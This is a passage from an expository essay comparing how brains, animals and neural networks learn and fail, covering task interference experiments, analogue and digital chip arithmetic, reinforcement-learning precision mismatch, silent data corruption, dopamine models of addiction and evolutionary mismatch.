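Activity before birth blurs the distinction further. Before an animal can see, bursts of signals called retinal waves sweep across its eyes. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of these waves from a simulator set to match chicks. The transformers developed three features that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems, none of which were present before training. Early layers became sensitive to edges, later layers became sensitive to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger parts of the image.

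The result shows that a general learner can build such a structure from retinal waves, but not how much of that structure a real embryo gets this way. Pandey and colleagues take the result as support for the view that brains get their structure by adapting to experience rather than from genetic instructions. However, retinal waves aren't experience of the world. The animal's own cells produce them by following a genetic program, so the waves could be how genetic instructions shape the brain.

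A universal limit on data has to include inherited information, as the limits on computing time did. Comparing two learners over their lifetimes is easier if inherited information is treated as a built-in preference. Such preferences can also cause errors. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects jumped to another place while out of sight. The chicks still behaved as if a hidden object stayed where it had disappeared. That expectation would be correct in the real world, but a learner with no preference and enough data from the virtual world should have done better there.

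### Learning a second task

Equal training is easiest to arrange with a task that nobody has met before. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* to compare how learning a second task affects a first in people and in neural networks. They measured both interference and transfer, the help that earlier learning gives to later learning.

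People learned where six imaginary plants grow on a planet, shown as a ring. Each plant had a summer and a winter place, and the angle between the two was the same for every plant within a task, for instance 120 degrees clockwise. On each trial, people marked the plant's summer place and saw the right answer, then did the same for winter. They could memorise each winter place or work out the angle. For one plant in the first task, they never saw the right winter place, which tested whether they could apply the angle to it.

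After 120 trials of task A, six new plants appeared and task B began, without any announcement. The angle stayed the same for 103 people, changed by 30 degrees for 101, and changed by 180 degrees for another 101. After 120 trials of task B, the first six plants returned. This time people saw the right answers for summer but not for winter, so their winter answers showed which angle they were now using.

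Each person had a partner network that received the same plants in the same order with the same angles. The networks had two layers of weights and were linear, so each unit only added up its weighted inputs. Every plant had its own input unit, so every pair of plants was equally different in the network's input. The networks trained for longer than the people.

People and networks both transferred most when the angle stayed the same, a little less when it changed by 30 degrees, and least when it changed by 180 degrees. When they returned to task A, the 30-degree change caused more interference than the 180-degree change. The networks applied task B's angle to task A's plants every time after a 30-degree change, but went back to the old angle without any loss after a 180-degree change. People were also more likely to use the wrong angle after the smaller change, and a second sample showed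 the same result.

The effect was much smaller in people than in networks. The probability that people used task B's angle was about 0.2 higher after a 30-degree change than after a 180-degree change, while for networks the difference was 1.0, the largest possible. When task B began with the opposite angle, the networks placed the new plants almost exactly opposite the right place, as one would expect from applying the old angle, but people's answers were spread all around the ring. People may have noticed after a plant or two that the old angle no longer worked, and started guessing.

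### Why a small change does more damage than a large one

The effect of task similarity on a linear network follows from geometry. The network's answer for a plant has a summer part and a winter part, and the winter part is the summer part turned by the task's angle. If the angle changes by δ, the two tasks overlap by cos(δ/2), where 1 means they use the same combinations of output and 0 means they share none. The overlap is 1 for no change, 0.97 for 30 degrees and 0 for 180 degrees. At 180 degrees, the summer parts agree and the winter parts are opposite, so their contributions to the overlap cancel.

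With an overlap of 0.97, the network learns task B fastest by adjusting the connections that already turn summer places into winter places. The plants of task A use those same connections, so their winter places move too. With no overlap, adjusting the old connections doesn't help, so the network has to build new ones, which takes longer but leaves the old ones unchanged. Holton and colleagues confirmed this inside the networks, where the two tasks used the same two dimensions of the hidden layer after a 30-degree change, and two pairs of dimensions at right angles to each other after a 180-degree change.

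The "large" change is harmless because it makes the tasks unrelated in this particular sense, not because of its size. A 90-degree change would leave an overlap of 0.71 and should still cause some interference. If the network had to give only the winter place, a 180-degree change would reverse every answer, so the overlap would not cancel out and the tasks would be related. The finding that similar tasks interfere more therefore depends on how the tasks are related for the learner, which is hard to determine when the learner is a person.

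### Lumpers and splitters

People fell into two groups after a 30-degree change, which the average does not show. When task A returned, 38 of the 80 people who had learned task B used the new angle, and the other 42 went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, after Charles Darwin's remark about naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

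They could produce both patterns in networks by changing only the size of the random starting weights. A network that starts with small weights has almost no internal response to a new plant, so training has to create one. The new response fits the network's existing connections, which all the plants end up sharing. Researchers call this rich learning. In lazy learning, the network starts with large weights and already has a strong, random response to every plant. These responses hardly overlap in a layer with many units, so the network can attach the right answers to each plant separately and change little else.

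| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when task B begins | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for the plant without feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Probability of using task B's angle when task A returns | low (defines the group) | high (defines the group) | 0.20 | 1.0 |

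An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5. Lumpers did better wherever the angle helped, while splitters were better at remembering summer places, which follow no rule, so it is unlikely that one group was just paying more attention. Splitters were also better at saying whether a plant had first appeared early or late in the experiment (90%, against 76% for lumpers).

The match is only in behaviour. Holton and colleagues point out that nothing in a brain corresponds directly to the size of the starting weights, and that they have no recordings to show whether lumpers' brains merge the two tasks. They cite a study that found less interference in mice whose neurons kept the tasks more separate. It is also unclear whether people who lump plants would lump anything else.

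Holton and colleagues describe a trade-off between transfer and interference that people and networks share. It applies to learners that reuse the same connections without recording which task they belong to, but not to every learner. A short program could begin task B with the old angle, correct it when the first winter answers turn out wrong, and store both angles, each with a list of its plants. It would transfer as well as a lumper and return to task A without interference. People and networks also have all the information the program needs, since no plant appears in both tasks. Continual learning can be NP-hard in general, but keeping two angles and two lists is easy.

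### Training in blocks and mixed training

Standard networks avoid most interference when examples of both tasks are mixed together, because every training step then has to suit both. People sometimes do better with one task at a time. In *Comparing Continual Task Learning in Minds and Machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), people learned by trial and error which trees would grow well in two gardens. In one garden, growth depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. In a final test that mixed the gardens, people who had trained in long blocks did better than people whose training had switched between the gardens at random. Networks trained on the same images did better after mixed training, and after training in blocks they had largely lost the ability to do the first task.

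Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism for this in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals*. They made two changes to an ordinary network that receives a signal for the current garden. The first makes part of the signal carry over from earlier trials. If 60% carries over each time, the signal is more than 99% correct after ten trials in the same garden, but right after a switch it is still mostly the signal for the other garden. Under mixed training, the network rarely gets a clear signal and tends to learn a compromise that ignores the garden.

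The second change is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. It links each garden's signal to the hidden units that are useful in that garden and lets the signal switch the others off. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the answer, so gradient descent does not change its weights. The network can therefore learn the second task without losing the first. With both changes, the network did well after blocked training and worse after mixed training, as people had.

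A few changes to a network running on the same chips are enough to reverse its preference, so the opposite preferences of people and standard networks come from the learning program. Brains may not use the same mechanism as the changed network, since other changes might also fit the results.

People don't always learn better in blocks. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by 12 artists and later asked who had painted new ones. People did better when the artists had been mixed than when they had been shown in blocks, although most believed the reverse. Seeing different artists side by side may draw attention to what distinguishes them. In the gardens experiment, the difficulty was keeping two rules for the same trees apart, and long blocks helped with that. The plants experiment also trained people in blocks, but nearly half of those with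 similar angles still mixed them up. Unlike the gardens experiment, it gave no signal to mark the task.

### When separate modules remove interference

Switching units on and off by task divides a network into modules. The most thorough version is *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu and colleagues, 2016), which adds a new set of units for every task and freezes the old ones. New units can receive the output of old ones, so earlier learning still helps, and later training can't damage it. Like the short program for the plants, this gives transfer without interference. But the network grows with every task, and it needs a signal identifying the current task.

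A network of fixed size has to let modules overlap. If each task uses a random fifth of 1,000 hidden units, two tasks share about 40 units, a fifth of what each uses, and interference between them is small. After 100 tasks, the average unit belongs to 20 of them, and training on later tasks can undo much of what the network learned from earlier ones. *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) found that activating a different subset of units for each task worked best when combined with a method that protects important weights from change.

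Modules also don't help if the network uses the wrong one. In the gardens experiment, the choice is trivial because a signal indicates the garden. In the plants experiment, a network would have to detect from its errors that a second task had begun, and then store which plants belonged to it. A 180-degree change is easy to detect because it produces very large errors, but a 30-degree change produces small errors that look much like the result of imprecise knowledge of the old angle, so a learner may correct the old module when it should have started a new one.

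Holton and colleagues tried a modular network on the plants, as well as networks that replay old examples or protect important weights, and none behaved like the splitters. Those methods are meant to prevent interference while keeping the benefit of a shared rule. Splitters seem to have avoided interference by memorising more and generalising less, and they were worse at applying the rule to new plants. Holton and colleagues suggest that replay and the protection of old memories may take longer in people than the experiment, which lasted about 35 minutes.

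## Experiments on the hardware: chips and brain chemistry

A chick and a network given the same training still differ in both learning program and hardware. Researchers can separate the two in machines by running one trained network on different chips. Two chips that did exactly the same arithmetic would give the same answers, so hardware can cause an error only where it computes something other than what the program specifies. Analogue chips do this constantly, and digital chips do it whenever they round a number. Nobody can run a person's mind on another brain, but drugs can alter a brain's chemistry while its past experience stays the same.

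### One network on two kinds of chip

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A digital chip has to fetch the weights from memory first, which takes time and energy. An analogue memory chip does the calculation inside the memory. Each weight is the conductance of a tiny device, each input is a voltage, and the current through the device is the product of the two. Currents that flow into the same wire add up. For example, 0.2 volts across a device of 30 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across one of 40 microsiemens produce currents of 6 and 4 microamps, so the wire carries 10 microamps. If the second device's conductance is actually 43 microsiemens, the wire carries 10.3 microamps and the answer is slightly wrong.

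Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran a CIFAR-10 network on an analogue chip built by IBM, their employer. The network classified 88.4% of test images correctly in ordinary software and 84.3% on the chip. They then tried three kinds of adversarial attack, counting only images the network had classified correctly beforehand. The attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on any digital version.

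Some of this improvement came from software. Before moving the network to the chip, the researchers retrained it with random noise in its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's errors, and the retraining alone made it harder to fool. Rounding the retrained weights to 4 bits for a simulated digital chip made it even harder to fool.

The chip has several sources of noise. Programming never sets a device to exactly the intended conductance, the conductance fluctuates from one reading to the next, and the circuits that read the currents add noise to the output. Lammie and colleagues simulated weight noise and output noise separately, each at a strength that lowered ordinary accuracy by 5%. Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise is the same for every input. Weight noise alone had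 to be strong enough to lower accuracy by at least 5% to match the real chip's robustness. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1% or 2.5% gave much less protection.

Fixed noise protected the chip as well as noise that changed during use. This suggests that the main reason the chip is hard to attack is not that its noise changes during use.

Attacks designed using measurements from the chip itself worked better than attacks designed on a simulation of it, but still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital version. Such an attack suits only one copy of the chip, because every copy has its own programming errors.

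An analogue chip can also lose accuracy even when its task stays the same, because its conductances drift. In the simulations, accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. The images were the same throughout, so this loss is specific to the hardware.

### How much protection survives an informed attack

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much protection remains when an attack takes the hardware into account. They simulated three analogue designs, whose outputs deviated from the exact result by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks changed each colour value by at most one brightness step out of 255.

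| Simulated hardware | Unaltered images | Attack designed for digital hardware | Attack designed for the 26% design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 92.4% | 19.6% | not tested |
| Analogue, 7% deviation | 90.4% | 17.6% | 43.5% |
| Analogue, 14% deviation | 90.4% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| Analogue, 26% deviation | 88.3% | 55.0% | 28.8% |

Under an attack that ignored the hardware, accuracy on the least exact design was 35.3 percentage points higher than on digital hardware. This advantage shrank to 9.2 points when the attack took that design into account. With changes of up to two brightness steps, the advantage shrank from 16.7 points to 1.4. The attack designed for the 26% design did much less damage to the 7% design than the attack that ignored the hardware did, so tailoring an attack to the wrong chip can make it less effective.

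Analogue hardware can also be more vulnerable than digital hardware. Roy and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't use the network's weights and changes each colour value by up to four steps. Accuracy under this attack was 18.9% on digital hardware. On the 26% design, it was 30.4% when the attacker had studied only the digital version, but 1.3% when the attacker had studied the analogue one.

The protection doesn't require analogue hardware. Rounding each input to 4 bits on a digital chip raised accuracy to 55.3% under the attack that wasn't designed to counter the rounding, about the same as the best analogue design. The weakness therefore seems to come mostly from the trained network, and imprecise hardware mainly makes it harder to find. The image tests on monkeys and people may have missed some weaknesses for the same reason.

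The same chip can also affect two networks differently. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, simulated adversarially trained networks on the 14% and 26% designs. On the 26% design, these networks lost an average of 10.3 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. One adversarially trained network lost 20.1 points. Measurements showed that errors in early layers affected the last layers more after adversarial training.

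Against attacks that used the networks' weights, the analogue hardware helped only when the changes to the images were larger than those in training. The gain was then 5 to 10 points, against attacks that did not account for the hardware. A network trained to tolerate small changes in its input can thus become less tolerant of small errors in its own calculations.

### How digital chips round numbers

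Digital chips also compute approximately, because they store each value in a limited number of bits. Two common formats, FP16 and BF16, use 16 bits, one of them for the sign. The exponent bits give the value's rough size as a power of two, and the fraction bits place it between that power and the next. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. BF16 therefore covers a much wider range (up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, compared with about 65,500 for FP16) but in coarser steps.

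Between 1 and 2, BF16 values are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. The nearest to 1.003 is 1, so BF16 stores 1.003 as 1, with a rounding error of 0.003. FP16 values in this range are 1/1,024 (about 0.00098) apart. The nearest to 1.003 is three steps above 1, at about 1.00293, so the rounding error is about 0.00007.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Chips usually keep such sums in a more precise format and round only the result, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

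### Training a policy that did not act

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, each answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The model's policy is the probability it gives each possible next token. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the weight changes with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same text. As a result, training adjusts a slightly different policy from the one that generated the answers.

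Suppose the generating program gives an answer a probability of 2% and the training program gives it 1%. The answer then appears twice as often as it would under the trained policy, so it has twice the influence it should. Tiny differences per token can produce such a gap, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the training program gives each of 5,000 tokens a 0.1% lower probability, its probability for the whole answer is about 150 times lower. If the differences go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical gap is about 7%.

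In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to BF16, the usual number format for training language models. With FP16, the gap between the two programs' probabilities for whole answers was about 24 times smaller. To test whether this affects learning, they collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on them.

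| Format and training method | Highest accuracy on these problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction for the mismatch | 73% or 84% | Performance collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% or 88% | Performance collapsed later |
| BF16, correction for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Where the table gives two figures, they come from two software packages that implement the same method. The mismatch grew before each collapse. Eventually, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both used the same weights. FP16 also made training more stable in larger models and in a model from another family.

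Before reinforcement learning, the model scored about the same at mathematics in BF16, FP16 and a 32-bit format, so FP16 by itself did not make it better. The harm came from feeding the rounding differences back into training, where each update can affect the next.

Training in BF16 was also stable when the model generated its answers in the 32-bit format, but generation then took nearly three times as long. The corrections in the table multiply each answer's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.5 in the earlier example, and limit the effect of very large ratios. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing versions add about 25% to the computation needed for training. They also object that a correction still produces model weights suited to the training program, while users receive answers from the generating program.

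NVIDIA researchers made the rounding coarser instead. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated answers in an 8-bit format with three fraction bits, which spaces numbers between 1 and 2 at intervals of 0.125. This made generation about 10% to 20% faster for a model with 8 billion weights. The model learned about as well as with BF16 when they corrected for the mismatch token by token, but it was less accurate without the correction.

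Qiu and colleagues' BF16 comparison run also trained successfully without correction, so BF16 doesn't always lead to collapse. They updated the weights once for each batch of answers, while Qi and colleagues updated them four times in their test, which may partly explain the difference.

Some architectures are more sensitive to rounding than others. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a small difference in rounding can change which ones receive it. In such a model, Qiu and colleagues found that the mismatch grew during training in both formats. Calculating the choice of subnetworks in BF16 instead of the 8-bit format reduced the mismatch, but a 32-bit format helped little more.

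The failure depends on the combination of number format and learning rule, because a developer can prevent the collapse by changing either one. Qi and colleagues, however, call precision the root cause of the instability.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even when a developer sets them to always choose the most probable token. Graphics chips do many calculations at once, and a popular explanation was that these finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in a different order each time, with different rounding.

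Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They found that the operations that generate text normally give identical results when rerun on identical input. However, the number of requests that a server processes together varies, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in a user's answer.

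Researchers asked a large open model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same on the same chips. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software increased the time to generate 1,000 answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

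Rounding is still part of the explanation, because with exact arithmetic the order of additions wouldn't matter. But He and colleagues point out that servers with other types of chip would show the same variation if their software depended on batch size. Someone comparing a busy server with a quiet one that used different chips could easily blame the chips, so a fair test of hardware has to hold the software and its workload fixed.

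The same method is another remedy for the mismatch in reinforcement learning. When He and colleagues made the training and generating programs produce bit-for-bit identical results, a training run that had otherwise collapsed stayed stable without a correction.

### Chips that miscalculate silently

Rounding follows fixed rules, but a defective chip can give a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Causes include manufacturing defects that testing missed and circuits that wear out, and some defects appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy use. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. Numerical faults can also degrade commercial AI services, but their effects are easier to isolate in training,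 where researchers can repeat every step on a machine without the defect.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 computers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy computer at the same time, and fixed the order of every calculation so that any difference between the two had to come from a fault.

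On the worst computer, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while some of the others made no errors in the same test. Individual values were sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 100. The effect on the gradient, which determines how the weights change, was much smaller. When both computers started each step with the same weights, their gradients never differed by more than 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

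Without this repeated reset, the weights on the faulty computers moved steadily away from those on the healthy one, although the training error stayed almost identical. One computer made no errors for 450 steps, but its weights drifted quickly after the first errors occurred. Weights drifted about as fast on computers with rare errors as on those with frequent ones. A small change to the weights alters every later gradient, so a few errors are enough to make the weights diverge.

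Training on a faulty computer usually still produced an equally good model. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing language model further on several sets of questions. On one set about everyday situations, the model trained on a healthy computer answered 90.8% correctly. A second model, trained on a healthy computer with the examples in a different order, answered 89.5% correctly and disagreed with the first on 6.7% of the questions. Models from almost all the faulty computers scored about 90% and disagreed with the first model on no more than 6.7% of the questions.

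On three of the faulty computers, the training error jumped. Training recovered on two of them and produced normal models. On the third, a jump came near the end of training, and the final model answered none of the questions correctly. It might also have recovered with more training, so the timing of a fault can matter as much as its size.

Recurring faults are harder to tolerate than isolated ones. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated permanent defects in 7,664 training runs, using error patterns from a detailed simulation of an NVIDIA chip. The models tolerated rare errors, but errors in some circuits and number formats made training fail even at moderate rates. Tyagi and colleagues also distinguish errors in a unit's output, which directly affect only one training step, from errors in a weight's gradient, which alter the weight itself and persist.

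The damage also depends on which bit is wrong. In BF16, flipping the last fraction bit of the number 3 turns it into about 3.016. Flipping one of its exponent bits can multiply it by 2⁶⁴, to about 5.5 × 10¹⁹. In FP16, a single flip can turn 3 into at most 768. BF16's wide range is usually an advantage, but here it makes the worst error larger.

Ma and colleagues tried to detect faults with an arithmetic check that took little computation, applied to each calculation, but it was unreliable. They suggest recomputing some of the work on extra chips and comparing the gradients. If engineers catch an error before it changes the weights, they can replace the wrong gradient with the right one, and no damage remains. Copying the healthy computer's weights after each step, as in the gradient experiment, also stopped the errors from accumulating.

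If the comparison comes after an error has entered the weights, recomputing the step is not enough, because even a perfect chip would start the next step from the wrong weights. Engineers then have to return to an earlier saved copy. Repeating a step on the same chip might not help either, since a permanent defect can produce the same error again. Monitoring can also hide a fault. One computer rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues checked every part of the calculation, but it made them at every step under lighter monitoring, probably because the frequent checks reduced the load on its chips.

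### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Brains also use a signal that guides changes in their connections. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, over large parts of the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague reviewed recordings from such neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. After the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice did not arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

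This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error. In the simplest case, it is the reward received minus the reward expected, δ = r − V. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to its expectation, giving V + αδ, where α is the learning rate. Suppose a cue always precedes a reward of 1, the expectation starts at 0, and α is 0.1. The error is 1 on the first trial, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. After 50 trials the expectation is above 0.99, so the error is almost zero and learning has nearly stopped.

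### A drug effect that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine levels by blocking the proteins that remove dopamine after its release. Nicotine and opioids raise them in other ways. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish proposed that this increase acts like a prediction error that no expectation can cancel. In his model, the drug adds an amount D to the ordinary error, and the total can never be less than D.

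With α = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the value of the drug rises by at least 0.05 on every trial. It reaches at least 10 after 200 trials and 50 after 1,000, and it has no upper limit, while the value of a natural reward of 1 never exceeds 1. A person in this model first gives up small rewards for the drug, then larger ones, and becomes less and less sensitive to its price.

The unlimited growth depends on the rule that the error can't fall below D. If the drug only added D to the ordinary error, then for a drug with a natural reward of 1 and a D of 0.5, the error would be 1 − V + 0.5, which reaches zero when the value V is 1.5. The learner would overvalue the drug by half, but learning would still stop. A corrupted teaching signal therefore causes runaway learning only if the learner's expectations can't offset the corruption. Even then, something else must eventually stop the growth, because no real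 brain can represent an infinite value.

### Testing the model with cocaine

Blocking is a standard effect in animal learning. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then appears together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. Redish's model predicts that the earlier training should make little difference when the reward is a drug, because the error is then always at least D. At the numbers above, a light added after training with the tone would gain 0.05 per trial, or 1.0 after 20 trials, compared with about 1.25 in a rat that had never learned about the tone.

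Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested whether blocking occurs with cocaine in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus*. Some rats learned that one cue accompanied cocaine before the researchers added a second cue, while others had no such training. The rats with earlier training learned less about the second cue. Blocking occurred with cocaine as it does with food, which suggests that rats can come to expect the drug's effect and stop learning from it.

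The result counts against the claim that cocaine always produces an error, but the underlying idea is still plausible. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected sugar reward arrived. Blocking should have prevented the rats from learning about the added cue, but they learned about it anyway. An artificial dopamine signal can therefore override blocking, as the model requires. Cocaine may differ because it raises dopamine for minutes, while the stimulation was brief and coincided exactly with the reward.

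The answer may also vary between drugs and between animals. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) reported that blocking was absent in the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli and colleagues, 2009) changed Redish's model so that long drug use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. This higher baseline reduces the error, and the model predicts blocking with cocaine. Redish's later paper with Jensen and Johnson, *A Unified Framework for Addiction* (2008), described ten ways decision-making can fail in addiction, only one of which was a false dopamine signal.

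### Whether the weakness is general

How a teaching signal goes wrong clearly depends on the hardware. Cocaine acts on a protein that chips don't have, and changing the number format can't help a brain. The underlying weakness could still be general, since any learner that relies only on a teaching signal will learn the wrong thing if that signal is wrong.

The two-world argument applies here too. Suppose an action has a true value of 1.5 in world A, while in world B its true value is 1 and a fault adds 0.5 to the signal. A learner that receives only the signal gets 1.5 in both worlds, so it cannot value the action correctly in both. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If any reward signal could be false in any way, no learner can be sure of doing much better than the worst possible learner.

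They also showed that the problem can become solvable when the learner has several sources of information about the same reward. Recomputing a gradient on a second chip works for this reason, as long as the two chips don't share a defect. The failure is therefore universal only among learners that can't check their teaching signal.

Many people with an addiction know that the drug is harming them and want to stop, so a lack of information can't fully explain why they continue. If the dopamine account is right for some of them, what they know doesn't sufficiently correct the values that dopamine has trained. The error would then come from how the brain combines different kinds of learning, and another learner with the same information could avoid it.

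## Failures seen outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how conditions changed. Wild animals and commercial AI systems also face changes that nobody designed as a test, and their failures show which errors matter in practice.

### Animals in changed habitats

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with empty beer bottles. The females are large, shiny and brown, with small dents in their wing cases. The bottles were also shiny and brown, but bigger, with rows of small bumps near the base. The researchers put four bottles on the ground, and within half an hour two attracted males, which stayed until someone removed them. A wine bottle without bumps attracted none, but it was also a different shade of brown, so it is unclear which feature mattered.

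*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference to the bottles' exaggerated versions of the colour, gloss, texture and size by which males recognise females. This resembles the pigeons' peak shift, except that the beetles presumably inherited their preference rather than learning it.

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and have to reach the water quickly. On a dark beach, the horizon is normally brighter over the sea than over the land, so hatchlings reach the water by crawling towards the brightest part. Lamps behind the beach make the land side brighter, so the hatchlings crawl inland, where many die of exhaustion or are eaten by other animals.

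A learner that could use only brightness would always make this error where the land is brighter than the sea. Turtles also use shape, crawling away from tall, dark objects such as dunes. Species also respond differently to the colour of the lamp. Witherington and Bjorndal reported in 1991 that loggerhead hatchlings avoided yellow light, while green turtle hatchlings did not. The error therefore depends partly on how a species weighs its cues.

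An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer even though they survive or reproduce less well there than in another available habitat. Animals can't know in advance how many young they will raise somewhere, so they rely on cues that were associated with success in the past. Mayflies, for example, find water by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that asphalt can polarise light more strongly than water does, which leads mayflies to lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die.

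To establish that a habitat is a trap, researchers have to show that animals prefer it and that they do worse there. Finding many animals in a poor habitat isn't enough, because stronger rivals may have forced them into it. Robertson and Hutto (2007) compared olive-sided flycatchers in burned forest, a natural habitat for them, with others in selectively logged forest, which looks similar. The birds preferred the logged forest, but their nests succeeded only about half as often there.

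A trap can make a population shrink. Suppose a female raises an average of 1.2 daughters in the good habitat and 0.6 in the trap. If 80% of females choose the trap, the average is 0.72 and the population declines, although it would grow if they all chose the good habitat.

### What breaks in an evolutionary mismatch

Biologists call such cases evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that reduces or eliminates a trait's ability to produce the effect natural selection favoured it for. Natural selection corresponds to training, and the ancestral environment to the training conditions. A mismatch doesn't have to be harmful. Mice in a place without cats can't use their ability to escape from them, but they are better off.

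Some errors occur even when the environment hasn't changed. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, give the example of a water flea that grows armour when it senses chemicals from predators. Suppose half of all ponds will have predators, and the chemical is present early on in 90% of those ponds and 10% of the others. If growing unneeded armour is as harmful as lacking needed armour, the best rule for a flea with only this cue is to grow armour whenever the chemical is present. This rule is still wrong 10% of the time in the conditions in which it evolved.

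If somebody then adds the chemical to every pond, all the fleas grow armour, though half don't need it. The first kind of error comes from a statistical limit, and the additional errors come from the change. A single flea with useless armour could be an example of either.

Cofnas sorts mismatches by what breaks:

| What breaks | Example |
|---|---|
| The trait does not develop properly | Thalidomide in the womb prevents a child's limbs from growing normally |
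| The trait develops but no longer works | Pale peppered moths lose their camouflage when pollution kills the pale lichen on trees |
| The animal misreads the world | A jackdaw reared by people later courts people |
| The animal reads the world correctly but responds wrongly | A cat in an apartment stalks, pounces and eats, but no longer combines these actions into a hunt |

Beetles that court bottles and turtles that crawl towards lamps misread their surroundings. Other cases are harder to classify. Cofnas's cat, which stalks shadows, could also be said to misread them as prey. Yong and colleagues use a similar classification and describe birds that hit windows as following normal flight behaviour with a harmful result. But these birds have presumably misread the glass as open air, which would put them in Cofnas's third category.

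The classification also doesn't determine whether another learner would make the same error. Cofnas describes bacteria in the northern hemisphere that follow the Earth's magnetic field down to water with little oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, the same behaviour would take them up towards oxygen. A bacterium that senses only the field's direction can't tell which hemisphere it is in, so it can't avoid the error. One that also senses oxygen would misread the world at first too, but it could then correct the error.

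### An AI failure that fits more than one category

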